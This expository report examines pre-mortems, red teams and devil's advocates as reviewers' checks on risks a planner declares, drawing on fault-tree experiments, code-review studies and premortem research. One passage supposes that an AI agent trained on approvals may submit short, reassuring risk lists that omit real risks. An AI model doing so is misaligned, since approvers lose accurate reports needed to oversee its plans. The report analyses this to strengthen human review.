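# Pre-mortems, red teams and devil's advocates as reviewers' checks on the risks a planner declares

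## Declared risks, and reviewers who draw up their own list

When a plan needs approval, the planner usually lists its risks, and the approver asks about the items on that list and decides. Pre-mortems, red teams and devil's advocates are three ways of having other people look for risks, so that the decision does not rest wholly on what the planner chose to write down. Armed forces, companies and, for some centuries, the Catholic Church have used one or another of them.

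*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a project to give military air-campaign planners state-of-the-art computer algorithms. One team member said nothing during the lengthy kickoff meeting. In a later session, the leader told everyone to suppose that the project had failed and to write down why. The silent member then volunteered that one of the algorithms would not easily fit on certain laptops used in the field. The software would take hours to run on them, and users needed quick results, so the project was impractical unless the team found a workaround. The algorithm developers had already built a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team added the shortcut, and the project went on, in Klein's words, "to be highly successful".

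Gary Klein, the psychologist who tells this story, devised the pre-mortem himself. He names neither the project nor the people, and outsiders cannot check whether the software would really have failed in the field. He also mentions no written list of risks. Anyone could have brought up the laptops at the team's meeting, but nobody did, so a list that the project manager drew up from that meeting would have lacked them too. The story doesn't prove that the method works, but it is a good illustration because the team already had the missing knowledge, in two separate places.

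In this report, the *proposer*, or planner, is the person, team or AI system that writes the plan and seeks approval for it. A *reviewer* is a person or AI system that examines the plan before approval and did not write it. A *declared risk* is one that the proposer lists in the plan, and an *omitted risk* is a real risk of the plan that is missing from that list. An omitted risk must be real because anyone can think of something that a list lacks. A *false alarm* is a risk that a reviewer raises but that is not real or does not matter. In an *independent first pass*, reviewers write their own list of risks before they see the declared one.

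Klein's team doesn't quite fit the roles of planner and reviewer. In his version of the exercise, a team that includes the project manager examines its own plan, and he does not say whether the man who raised the laptop objection had helped to write it. Outsiders brought in by an approver have less reason to be polite about the plan, but they may not know practical details such as which laptops are used in the field.

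### Why a risk goes missing

A real risk can be missing from the list because the proposer did not know of it, knew of it but kept quiet, or considered it and dismissed it. The list looks the same to the approver in each case, but the remedies differ.

Kutsch and Hall (2010), in *Deliberate ignorance in project risk management*, interviewed 18 managers of IT projects about risks that people had known of but ignored. The project budgets ranged from about £8,000 to £1 billion. Following an older classification of ignorance by Smithson, they distinguish error, where information is missing or wrong, from irrelevance, where people have the information and deliberately pay it no attention. One of several forms of irrelevance is taboo. Managers may limit how many new risks they identify because discussing them openly makes stakeholders anxious and may even lead them to cancel the project. Klein's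 developers also kept quiet about their shortcut, although Klein does not give their reason.

People leave out other risks because they consider them off topic. One manager told Kutsch and Hall that his team had looked for risks that were easy to identify, and added that "the project was not really at threat from these risks". It is easy to describe a lorry failing to arrive and the remedy of sending another. The human side of a project is harder to describe, so it tended to stay off the list. Risks also drop out when the parties cannot agree on them. In one project, a company worried about a quality problem more than its partner did because the customer would see the company's name on the telephone. In another, the consultancies in a consortium were competitors outside it and did not fully trust each other's accounts of the risks.

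Most of these off-topic and disputed risks are cases of dismissal, but dismissal can also lead to ignorance, because a manager who never looks at the human side of a project never learns what is there. Kutsch and Hall chose projects in which managers had faced extreme difficulties, and they interviewed only people responsible for running the risk process. Their interviews are good evidence that such omissions happen, and of how they happen, but not of how often.

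A reviewer helps most with risks the proposer has dismissed. The facts are already available, and the review needs somebody who weighs them differently, such as the person who will take the calls if something goes wrong. A reviewer can also help with risks the proposer did not know about, provided the reviewer knows something the proposer does not, as the man in Klein's story knew about the laptops. Five reviewers who have the same training as the proposer and read the same documents are likely to miss much of what the proposer missed. If nobody in the room has the knowledge, somebody has to get it, by running the software on the actual machine or by looking up how similar projects turned out.

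Silence is the awkward case because it has two different forms. In the mild form, people have noticed the problem but hold back out of manners or caution. McDermott (2023), on the blog of the American research organisation MITRE, described a class at which Klein handed out the agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands went up, including hers; the audience had spotted several things that could have made the class harder to follow. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* adds that candour is especially difficult at the start of a project, when harmony in the team is greatest and raising a problem can look disloyal. Reviewers can do much to reduce this kind of silence by making people feel freer to speak.

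The problem is harder when only the proposer knows the fact and gains by withholding it. A reviewer cannot find an omitted test result by reading the plan carefully. They might suspect that a large algorithm will run slowly on a small computer, but only a trial or the developers' measurements would establish that it takes hours. The reviewer needs information that does not come through the proposer, such as test logs or a conversation with staff who have no stake in approval.

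*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) splits the remedies for delays and cost overruns in much the same way, based on two explanations of why they happen. In the first, executives fall for the planning fallacy, deciding on the basis of delusional optimism instead of weighing gains, losses and probabilities. Taking an "outside view", which means judging the project by the record of comparable ones, reduces this. In the second, planners misrepresent the project strategically because their interests differ from those of the people they answer to. Correcting forecasts for optimism does nothing about that, and the study's remedies are transparency, accountability and better-aligned incentives.

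An approver rarely knows whether a planner left out a risk on purpose or never thought of it, because either planner will say that it never came up. This is a reason to expect less of any method that consists only of people reading a plan and thinking hard. All three methods below can become that kind of method if reviewers get only the plan.

### Where the three methods come from

The devil's advocate is the oldest of the three. The phrase began as a half-joking name for the Promoter of the Faith, a Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. Two entries in the Catholic Encyclopedia disagree about when the office began. Burtsell (1907), in *Advocatus Diaboli*, connects it with Pope Sixtus V and the year 1587, though his wording leaves open whether that is the date of the office or of the Vatican department around it. He finds the first formal mention of such an officer earlier,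 under Leo X (1513–21). According to Fanning (1911), in *Promotor Fidei*, Clement XI created the office on 7 April 1708, and other Church officials did the work before then.

Both entries describe a heavier duty than the modern phrase suggests. Burtsell writes that the Promoter had to prepare in writing every possible argument against the candidate, even those that seemed slight. Fanning mentions arguments such as natural explanations for alleged miracles and selfish motives for apparently heroic deeds, and adds that the case could not proceed until the Promoter's doubts were satisfactorily answered. Pope John Paul II reduced the office's power in 1983. In the general sense, a devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against a proposal, whatever that person believes. *Authentic dissent* is objection by someone who actually holds the opposing view. Whether an assigned devil's advocate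 can substitute for authentic dissent is a question for experiments.

Red teams come from Cold War war-gaming. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The Pentagon's Sigma games on Vietnam used the same colours. In the 1964 game, the Red Team at times contained smaller teams for China, North Vietnam, the Viet Cong and the Soviet Union, and officials played people whose conduct they knew something about. The first Sigma game, in February 1962, led to the conclusion that American intervention in Vietnam would not succeed. The United States intervened anyway, which shows that an approver can receive a warning and go ahead. The term "red team" now covers any group whose job is to challenge a plan or judgement, often from an opponent's point of view.

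"Red teaming" has a narrower meaning in computing. Red teaming a network means trying to break into it, and red teaming an AI model means attacking it to find its faults, for instance by writing prompts that might draw out dangerous instructions. In both cases the attacker has a working system to attack and can usually see whether the attack succeeded. People who red team a plan have to predict what would go wrong if somebody carried it out, and nobody can confirm most of those predictions at the time. A good record at breaking models is therefore weak evidence of skill at finding flaws in a plan. Here, "red team" means a team that examines plans unless the text mentions attacking a model.

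The usual reference for the pre-mortem is Klein's 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. In a pre-mortem, people are told that the plan has failed and each writes down why. The method is older than the article. McDermott, who took part in one at Klein's company as a new graduate around 2002, wrote that it was created more than 30 years before her post, which means the early 1990s or earlier. It was in print by 2003, when Klein published the book from which the US National Weather Service took the text of its staff handout, *The Pre-Mortem*. Klein adapted the name from "postmortem", moving the examination to a time when the patient can still benefit. He based the method on *prospective hindsight*, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened.

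### Two questions for the evidence

An approver with a plan and a declared list of risks needs to know whether a method finds real risks that the proposer omitted, and how many false alarms and how much time it involves. Advocates of these methods also claim broader benefits, which may be worth having. Klein, for example, writes that a pre-mortem makes team members feel valued and leaves them quicker to notice early signs of trouble.

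Suppose a plan has ten real risks and the proposer declares six. A reviewer lists twelve items, of which five repeat declared risks, two are real risks the proposer left out, and five are false alarms. The reviewer has found half of the omitted risks, with two and a half false alarms for each one found. Simply counting items would credit the reviewer with twelve. Much of the enthusiasm for pre-mortems depends on roughly this kind of count. Klein reports that prospective hindsight improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing a 1989 experiment. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the experimenters counted the reasons people gave and did not assess their quality.

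Scoring real plans is harder than scoring made-up ones. Klein mentions an executive at a very large company who explained the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project by saying that interest had waned once the CEO retired. Nobody could tell at the time whether this was an omitted risk or a false alarm, and if the company then protected the project against a change of leadership, nobody would ever find out. The more informative tests therefore use cases where someone already knows the answer, such as a historical project whose troubles are on record.

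McDermott says that a pre-mortem session can take less than 30 minutes, and the NWS handout allows about an hour. In another of Klein's examples, nobody mentioned time constraints during a 90-minute kickoff meeting, but the pre-mortem then revealed that the team had too little time to prepare its business case before a corporate review. If that is typical, a pre-mortem is worth the half-hour. But Klein does not report how many other reasons people wrote down in these sessions, or how long the project managers spent on the ones that came to nothing, which probably took most of the time. By requiring the advocate to write down even slight objections, the Church accepts many false alarms in order to miss very little. That may suit canonization, which is not urgent.

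The same questions arise when an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, submits a plan with its own notes on the risks. Air-campaign planning is again an area where software is moving in. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines AI decision support for the cycle in which the US military plans its daily air sorties, and sees an opportunity to revisit the 72 hours that deliberate planning has taken for decades. An agent can omit a risk for any of the reasons a human planner can. It may not know about the laptops in the field, or it may know about them and rate the risk as minor. If its training rewarded plans that people approved, it may also have favoured short, reassuring lists. The approver would then be no better off than when a human planner stays silent, whether or not the system has anything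 like a wish to hide the risk.

An agent can produce a plan and a fluent list of risks in minutes, while the people who must check them have no more time than before. A second AI system could do the reviewing, but if it is a copy of the first and works from the same documents, it may well lack the same facts. It can also write fifty objections as easily as five, so whoever has to approve the plan must sort the real risks from the false alarms.

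## Experiments on how a supplied list of risks hides what is missing from it

Approvers would have little use for pre-mortems or red teams if reviewers could reliably spot missing risks by reading the declared list for a few minutes. Three psychologists tested a similar ability in the 1970s, using a list of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some of the people who saw only half the list answered almost as if the other half did not exist.

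### The car that will not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used an engineering diagram called a fault tree, which puts a failure at the top and sorts its possible causes into branches. Their full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief. Below these were specific causes, such as lights left on or a transmission not in park. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems".

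Ninety-three college students saw the full tree of reasons a car might not start. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All of them estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed because a car would not start were due to each branch on the page, and their answers had to add up to 100. The instructions warned that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which was why the tree had a line for other problems.

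The full tree shows what a consistent answer to a pruned one would be. The students who saw it gave the starting system, ignition and mischief about 39 delays between them, and other problems about 8. Anyone whose tree lacks those three branches should therefore put about 47 under "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the averages for the students and for a group of car mechanics who later did the same task. In rounded percentages:

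| Group | Battery | Starting | Fuel | Ignition | Engine | Mischief | All other | Consistent "all other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students, full tree | 26 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 8 | |
| 29 students, pruned tree | 43 | – | 31 | – | 12 | – | 14 | 47 |
| 26 students, pruned tree | – | 36 | – | 34 | – | 7 | 23 | 61 |
| 13 mechanics, full tree | 41 | 11 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 3 | 6 | |
| 16 mechanics, pruned tree | 48 | – | 23 | – | 7 | – | 22 | 44 |

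The students with the first pruned tree moved only about a sixth of the removed branches' weight to "all other problems". They gave the rest to the branches that remained, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 although nobody had told them anything new about batteries.

The students given the first pruned tree answered almost as if they had never heard of starter motors, ignition faults or vandals. Dividing 100 delays among the four remaining lines, in the same ratio as the full-tree group, gives 43 for the battery, 32 for fuel, 12 for the engine and 13 for everything else. The students answered 43, 31, 12 and 14. The second pruned tree fits less well, since the same calculation predicts 17 for other problems and the students gave 23. But 23 is still far below 61, the full-tree group's total for other problems and the omitted causes.

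These figures don't measure how often cars broke down for each reason. The full-tree group was guessing too, and the mechanics thought batteries were a much more common cause than the students did. The experiment shows that people don't give a cause the same weight when it is left off the tree as when it is included.

A second study found the same thing. It also found that people who had seen a pruned tree judged starting failure, from all causes together, to be less likely than people who had seen the full tree did. This second result matters more for approval, because an approver has to decide whether the total risk is acceptable, and an incomplete list makes that total look smaller. Approvers seldom need to know how much of the risk comes from each item.

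The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which slightly understates their performance. They moved about two-fifths of the missing weight to "all other problems", whereas students given the same pruned tree moved a sixth. With 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, the difference could be due to chance, but in the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate and less biased. They still did not adjust fully for what the tree lacked. An expert reviewer is therefore worth having, but the mechanics still gave other problems only half of what their colleagues' figures implied.

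None of these people were reviewing a plan or had been asked to look for missing causes, and a reviewer told to look for gaps might well do better. But the students had a separate line for everything else and a sentence warning them that the list was incomplete, and a planner need not give a reviewer either of these.

### Forgetting, misfiling and trusting the list

Slovic and colleagues treat the result as a case of availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The habit usually works well because common things are easier to remember, but a list interferes with it by reminding people of some causes and not others. A later model of memory by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues explains both why people overestimate unlikely events when something cues them and why they neglect events that nothing cues.

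The same numbers could come from people who forgot nothing. A student might think of a worn spark plug, find no ignition branch on the page, and count it under the engine, which would shift the missing weight to the listed branches. Or the student might sensibly infer that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, so whatever remains must be small.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate these explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was. Separately, they observed people thinking up causes of a fault, to isolate the effect of memory, and sorting causes into categories, to measure the error in sorting. They found that biased availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity added to the problem wherever the tree's designer could not remove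 it. Credibility caused none of the underestimation of "all other", although people had clear expectations of what a believable fault tree looks like.

Reviewers who forget a risk may already know enough to identify it, but the declared list draws their attention elsewhere. The remedy is to have them write down the risks they think of before they see the list.

Misfiling needs a different remedy. Reviewers have to write specific items, and the proposer has to say what each declared risk includes. Suppose a plan for a new payroll system lists "data migration" as a risk. A reviewer thinks of the retired staff, whose records are in an older format, and assumes that the item covers them, but the planner meant only current staff. Both have been careful, yet neither has listed the risk to the retired staff's records. An independent first pass could fail here too, if the reviewer crosses out "old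 pension records" on finding "data migration" among the declared risks.

The finding on credibility suggests that trust in the person who wrote the list did not cause the error, so telling reviewers to be suspicious is unlikely to prevent it. The result may not carry over fully to an office, though, where the list can come from a respected colleague with a good record or a manager who wants the plan approved.

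*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* complicates the memory explanation. People who came up with fewer reasons for failure gave "all other problems" a larger share than people who came up with more. Producing the longer list felt harder, and people apparently took the effort as a sign that little remained to find. This happened mainly to those who knew less about the subject, while more knowledgeable people's judgements followed the reasons they had recalled. Telling a junior reviewer to find twenty more risks could therefore backfire, because the reviewer might struggle to reach twelve and conclude that the plan has few other problems. It is safer to ask for the few risks that worry the reviewer most, and to rely on those risks rather than on the reviewer's impression of how many are left.

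*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) suggests another cause, which is that people who have to spread probability over a set of categories may start with equal shares and then adjust too little. In five studies, answers drifted towards equal shares. The drift was smaller among people who knew the subject better, but top experts in decision analysis also showed it. According to the study, memory, ambiguity and guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully explain the pattern. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a later replication of related work, also supports the effect but found it more dependent on context than expected.

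Equal shares cannot fully explain the car experiment's results. A pruned tree had four branches, so equal shares would give each one 25%. People who started there, believed the right figure for "other problems" was nearer 47%, and adjusted too little should have ended between 25% and 47%. But the three pruned groups averaged 14%, 23% and 22%, all below 25%. People must also have overlooked some of the missing causes or assigned them to the wrong branch.

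The equal-shares effect matters even for a list that omits nothing. If a planner splits delays into five items and gives security a single line, the security risk will tend to look smaller than it should. Reviewers who draw up their own list will probably divide the subject differently, and the approver can see both ways of dividing it.

### Code reviewers who start from an AI's findings

Code review is closer to the approver's situation than the car puzzle, because the reviewer is there to find faults. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano and colleagues, 2024), 29 experts reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. They accepted most of the AI's findings as valid, and tended to concentrate on the parts of the code it had flagged instead of searching elsewhere. Experts who started from the AI's review reported more minor problems than those who worked unaided,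 but did not report more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

The result on serious faults is the one most likely to be out of date, because it came from the language models of 2024. A current model should catch more of these faults, and a reviewer who starts from its findings may well do better than one who starts without them. But the tendency to look where the AI points comes from the human reviewer, and a better AI gives that reviewer less reason to look elsewhere. If the AI finds nine of ten serious faults, a reviewer who checks only those nine will miss the tenth.

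An approver who reads an AI agent's plan and its notes on the risks is in much the same position as the experts in Tufano's experiment, who had a second opinion on somebody else's code. But the agent's notes are about its own plan, so whatever led it to leave a risk out of the plan's design may also have kept that risk out of the notes.

### Writing the list first

Reviewers should therefore list the risks themselves before seeing the planner's list, which means the approver has to remove the risk section from the plan before sending it to them. Outside reviewers of a real safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, have likewise assessed the risks themselves first. Risks that appear only on the reviewers' list are ones the planner may have omitted, and somebody has to check whether they are real.

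The order matters because once a reviewer has read the declared risks, there is no way to find out what they would have thought of alone. An approver who first asks for the reviewer's own list can still hand over the declared risks later.

Reviewers' certainty that a declared list is complete would be poor evidence that it is, although asking them how sure they are would be quicker. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were right 90% of the time, a rate that would have justified odds of only 9 to 1. A 20-minute lecture on probability and odds helped somewhat, but people who heard it were still right only 83% of the time when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more.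 These questions were about causes of death, not gaps in a list, but a reviewer who is "completely sure" that nothing is missing is making the same kind of judgement.

Reviewers who start without a list can also miss risks, because they have no reminders and must rely on memory, which is already lopsided. The students with the full tree attributed 14 delays in 100 to the ignition system because seeing it listed reminded them that cars have one. In the same research on causes of death, people judged homicide about as frequent as death by stroke, although strokes killed about 11 times as many people. Their estimates correlated fairly closely (about 0.70) with the number of deaths reported in newspapers. Reviewers who follow the same news or remember the same famous project failure will tend to list the same vivid risks and miss the same dull ones.

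One way around this is to have someone other than the proposer prepare a list of broad headings, based on problems in earlier projects, to prompt reviewers. Any such list will also leave things out, so it makes sense for reviewers to spend the first ten minutes without it.

Some omitted risks come from connections between listed items, and most sets of headings would miss them. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart. A list with a separate line for the failure of each cooling system would have looked thorough but could still have missed this risk. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. Reviewers can look for these connections by asking which of the plan's safeguards depend on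 the same cable, supplier or person. That question is easier to answer with the declared safeguards in view, which is a good reason for a second pass after the lists have been compared.

The most serious objection to the first pass is that it discards the planner's knowledge. The planner has usually spent far longer on the plan than any reviewer will, and the declared list may hold facts that no outsider could guess. Reviewers who never saw it would waste time on problems the planner had already solved. Holding the list back for an hour avoids most of this, as long as the reviewers then read it and are willing to strike out their own items. They may be unwilling, because people tend to defend a list they have written, and the approver would then have two partisan lists instead of one.

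Reviewers' lists also take time to write, and much of what they contain will repeat the declared risks, which gives only some reassurance that the planner was thinking sensibly. The extra items can also do harm. Slovic and colleagues note that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable whatever the evidence shows. They cite scientists who raised remote risks of contamination from recombinant DNA research, the splicing of genes from different organisms, and soon regretted it when a heated public debate overlooked that the dangers were hypothetical. A speculative item on a reviewer's list can likewise seem more probable once an approver has seen it in writing, so reviewers should say beside each item why they think the risk is real.

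Neither the fault-tree experiments nor the code-review experiment tested the first pass, in which reviewers list risks before reading the planner's list. A fair test would use old plans whose problems are on record and remove some of the known risks from the declared lists. Half the reviewers would write their own list first and half would start from the declared one, with the same total time. The results would count against the rule of writing first if both halves found the removed risks equally often, or if those who wrote first found a few more but raised many more false alarms. They would also count against it if reading the declared list prompted people to think of related risks they would otherwise have missed. This is quite possible, since a reminder of one fault in a fuel system may bring another to mind. Even if the rule passes, a plan that is small and easy to reverse may not justify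 the extra hour.

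## Experiments on imagining that a plan has already failed

In a pre-mortem, everybody writes down their own reasons for the plan's failure before anybody reads one out, so the first pass is close to independent. A pre-mortem differs from an ordinary request for risks because participants are told to treat the failure as a fact. Researchers have tried that instruction on students, army cadets, engineers and people predicting basketball results. Most researchers measured how confident participants felt about a plan afterwards, or how many reasons they wrote down. Very few checked whether the reasons were right.

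### What happens in a pre-mortem, and why

Klein begins the pre-mortem after the team has heard a briefing on the plan. People who know a plan only in outline will explain its failure with reasons that fit any project, such as poor communication or too little money. An approver should keep the planner's declared risks out of this briefing, as in any independent first pass.

Next the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In an ordinary critique, anyone who says what might go wrong is telling colleagues that their plan is weak. After the announcement, explaining the failure is the assigned task, and nobody can dismiss a reason as unlikely, because in the story the failure has already happened. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a guide to running the exercise with AI agents, adds that memory plays a part, since people think of more causes, and more specific ones,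 when they explain a definite past event than when they forecast an abstract future one. Outside reviewers have no colleagues to offend, so any help they get from the announcement probably comes through memory.

Everyone then spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein especially wants the reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic. If people talked at this point, the first speaker would set the subject for the rest, much as the branches of a fault tree did. Talking also seems to reduce the number of ideas. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, cites an older meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer unique ideas than people who worked separately.

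When everyone has finished writing, the leader asks each person in turn, starting with the project manager, to read out one reason that nobody has given yet. They keep going round the room until the leader has recorded every reason. Klein does not explain why the manager goes first, but a manager who starts by naming a fault in the plan makes it easier for the next person to name another. Taking one reason at a time also prevents a confident speaker from using up the session and gets a junior member's best point onto the list early.

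One drawback of the round is that it rewards people for having something left to say. McDermott wrote that in a pre-mortem she joined as a new graduate, she felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged. Someone under that pressure will probably pick a clever risk over a dull one, and a false alarm can sound as clever as a real risk.

After the session the project manager goes through the list alone, looking for ways to strengthen the plan. That suits a team improving its own work, but in an approval the project manager is the proposer, and this step lets the person whose omissions are in question choose which of them to act on. The approver should keep the list and ask the proposer for a written answer to each item. The Product on Purpose guide describes a pre-mortem that ends with only a list as "cargo-cult comfort". For each main cause of failure, it has the team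 set an early warning sign, a countermeasure, a person responsible and a condition for stopping the project, all before the team has put money into the work.

### How "more reasons" became "correct reasons"

The only research Klein cites in his article is an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible, and counted the reasons people gave. According to Collins's summary, people who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The participants did not review a plan, whether their own or someone else's.

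The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so a reviewer whose list grows from ten items to thirteen may have found three more omitted risks or raised three more false alarms.

Klein's article restated the result as a 30% increase in the ability "to correctly identify reasons". The word "correctly" makes the experiment appear to have measured accuracy, which nobody can judge without knowing why the event happened. The figure then spread to other fields. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for people who design machine-learning tools, repeats both the figure and the word "correctly". Its 2022 version, *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning*, drops the word and cites the 1989 experiment alongside Klein. It still describes a 30% better ability to identify "the reasons" for future outcomes,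 which implies that there was a fixed set of true reasons and that people found more of them.

The claim changed most in *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of how a community health centre could help patients to stop smoking. According to the study, prospective hindsight "enhanced the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%". This wording leaves out the reasons for the outcomes, so a reader would conclude that imagining a failure makes people better at predicting whether it will happen. The study's participants imagined that a new procedure had failed at their own clinics and wrote down why, which is a sensible exercise whether or not the figure is right.

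Some later writers have corrected the claim. Collins puts Klein's sentence next to his own for comparison, and Product on Purpose states that the 30% refers to the number of reasons and calls "30% better decisions" a misreading. An approver who sees the figure in a proposal for a new review process can take it to mean longer lists of reasons.

### Less confidence in the plan

Klein helped test the method himself. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 swine flu. In one of the five conditions, students imagined that the plan had already failed, while in others they listed pros and cons, or only cons. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list.

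The students who listed only cons were also looking only for faults, so asking for faults cannot by itself explain why the pre-mortem group lost more confidence. Veinott and colleagues attribute the difference to the certainty of the failure combined with the focus on reasons for it. The result supports Klein's claim that the exercise reduces the "damn-the-torpedoes attitude" of people who are overinvested in a project, although these students had not written the plan and had nothing invested in it.

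The drop in the students' confidence does not show that their judgement improved. If a plan has an 80% chance of success, a team whose confidence drops from 90% to 70% is as far from the truth as before. If a plan was sound enough to justify the team's original confidence, the exercise made the team's judgement worse. Nobody knew the right level of confidence in the H1N1 plan, so nobody could tell whether the students had moved closer to it.

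After the students thought of solutions to the problems, their confidence rose again, and it rose most in the pre-mortem group. An approver should be wary of that recovery. A proposer who imagines a failure, lists countermeasures and feels more confident has learned something only if the failure was likely and the countermeasures would work. A proposer who never thought of the real danger is still overlooking it when their confidence returns.

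Keysor and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 53 students and a very short plan. The students imagined an email from their university's IT department that warned of a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their password or lose network access. One group explained why this plan had completely failed, another explained why it had completely succeeded, and a third did an unrelated task. All the students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after.

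Confidence fell more in the group that imagined failure than in the other two groups, with an effect size of 0.81, which psychologists usually call large. Ratings of how well people understood the plan followed a similar pattern, but the differences could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up, 43 students did the pre-mortem either alone or with group discussion, and the two groups did not differ reliably in confidence or understanding. With about twenty people in each group, the follow-up could have missed a moderate difference, so it is weak evidence that the discussion can be skipped.

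Keysor and colleagues conclude that a small change in procedure led to better generation of ideas, but they report ratings of confidence and understanding and leave the study of reasons, solutions and forecasts to future work. The students had not written the password plan but would have been the ones carrying it out, so they were well placed to know why it might fail, for instance because people ignore emails that look like scams. Comparing how many students thought of this with how many users actually missed the deadline would have been more useful to an approver than the ratings.

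### Cadets on a challenge course

*Premortem light* (2016) reports on cadets in Michigan Technological University's officer training programme who wrote their own plans and carried them out. Working in small teams, they faced six unfamiliar field challenges, using a shortened pre-mortem for half of them and their usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans and fewer errors, and they got stuck on one approach less often. The course took no longer overall. The first report gives the number of cadets as 48 and a later account gives 52, but the two agree on the main results.

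The cadets' results are more useful to an approver than confidence ratings because errors on the course are things that actually went wrong. Each team tried both methods, so a strong team could not make one method look better just by being assigned to it. The results are also a small exception to Product on Purpose's conclusion that there is no strong evidence that pre-mortems improve final outcomes. But errors show only indirectly whether the cadets found risks they would otherwise have missed, because the pre-mortem may instead have made everyone more careful. With so few teams, the size of the gain is also uncertain.

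The cadets also had the advantage of being on the course minutes after imagining the failure, where they could act on what they had thought of. An approver cannot count on this, because an outside reviewer's warning has to reach the people who carry out the plan, and they have to believe it.

Researchers at the same university then compared the pre-mortem with a worst-case review, in which people consider the worst that could happen to a plan. This is a harder comparison because both methods direct attention to failure. In one experiment, 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, some alone and some in groups, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons than the worst-case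 review.

The two experiments differed in who wrote the plan, but also in how complex it was and whether people worked in groups, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with who wrote it. They therefore do not establish that imagined failure adds more when the plan is somebody else's, which would favour outside reviewers. The result with the 72 members is evidence against the idea that a pre-mortem will reliably lengthen a list by 30%. The gain depends partly on what the exercise replaces, and an organisation that already makes people think about worst cases may gain little.

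In both experiments, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons. If that holds for real plans, an approver with six reviewers would probably get a wider range of risks by asking three to imagine that the plan has failed and explain why, and three to describe the worst case, than by asking all six for pre-mortems. Neither experiment shows which method produced better reasons, because the researchers counted and sorted the reasons without knowing which risks were real.

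### The torpedo that had already gone wrong

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the pre-mortem or brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan, which none of them had written, and recommend changes. The plan proposed adding a proximity fuse, which sets off a torpedo when it comes near its target, to a torpedo that had until then used only a contact fuse, which sets it off when it hits something.

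The researchers based the plan on a historical case and knew which risks the people in that case had missed. A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which technique each team had used, checked the teams' lists for those risks. The panel also scored every risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted those above 70 on both as "quality" risks. It scored the recommended changes for creativity and usefulness in the same way.

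Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams found more quality risks, recommended better changes, and were better at finding "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks that the original project had missed. The thesis version, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, describes the pre-mortem as superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it was not superior in all of them.

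This is the best evidence for the pre-mortem as a check on declared risks, because the risks on the panel's key were real and the people in charge at the time had missed them. Confidence can rise or fall for no good reason, and a list can grow just by adding false alarms, but a match with a known omission is hard to dismiss.

The quality score is weaker evidence than the matches. A panel can judge a risk plausible without knowing whether it is real, and the creativity requirement penalizes ordinary risks. "The supplier delivers the fuses four months late" might score 95 for plausibility and 20 for creativity, and would then not count, although late suppliers delay many projects. Reviewers already tend to remember vivid dangers and forget dull ones, and such a score would reward that tendency.

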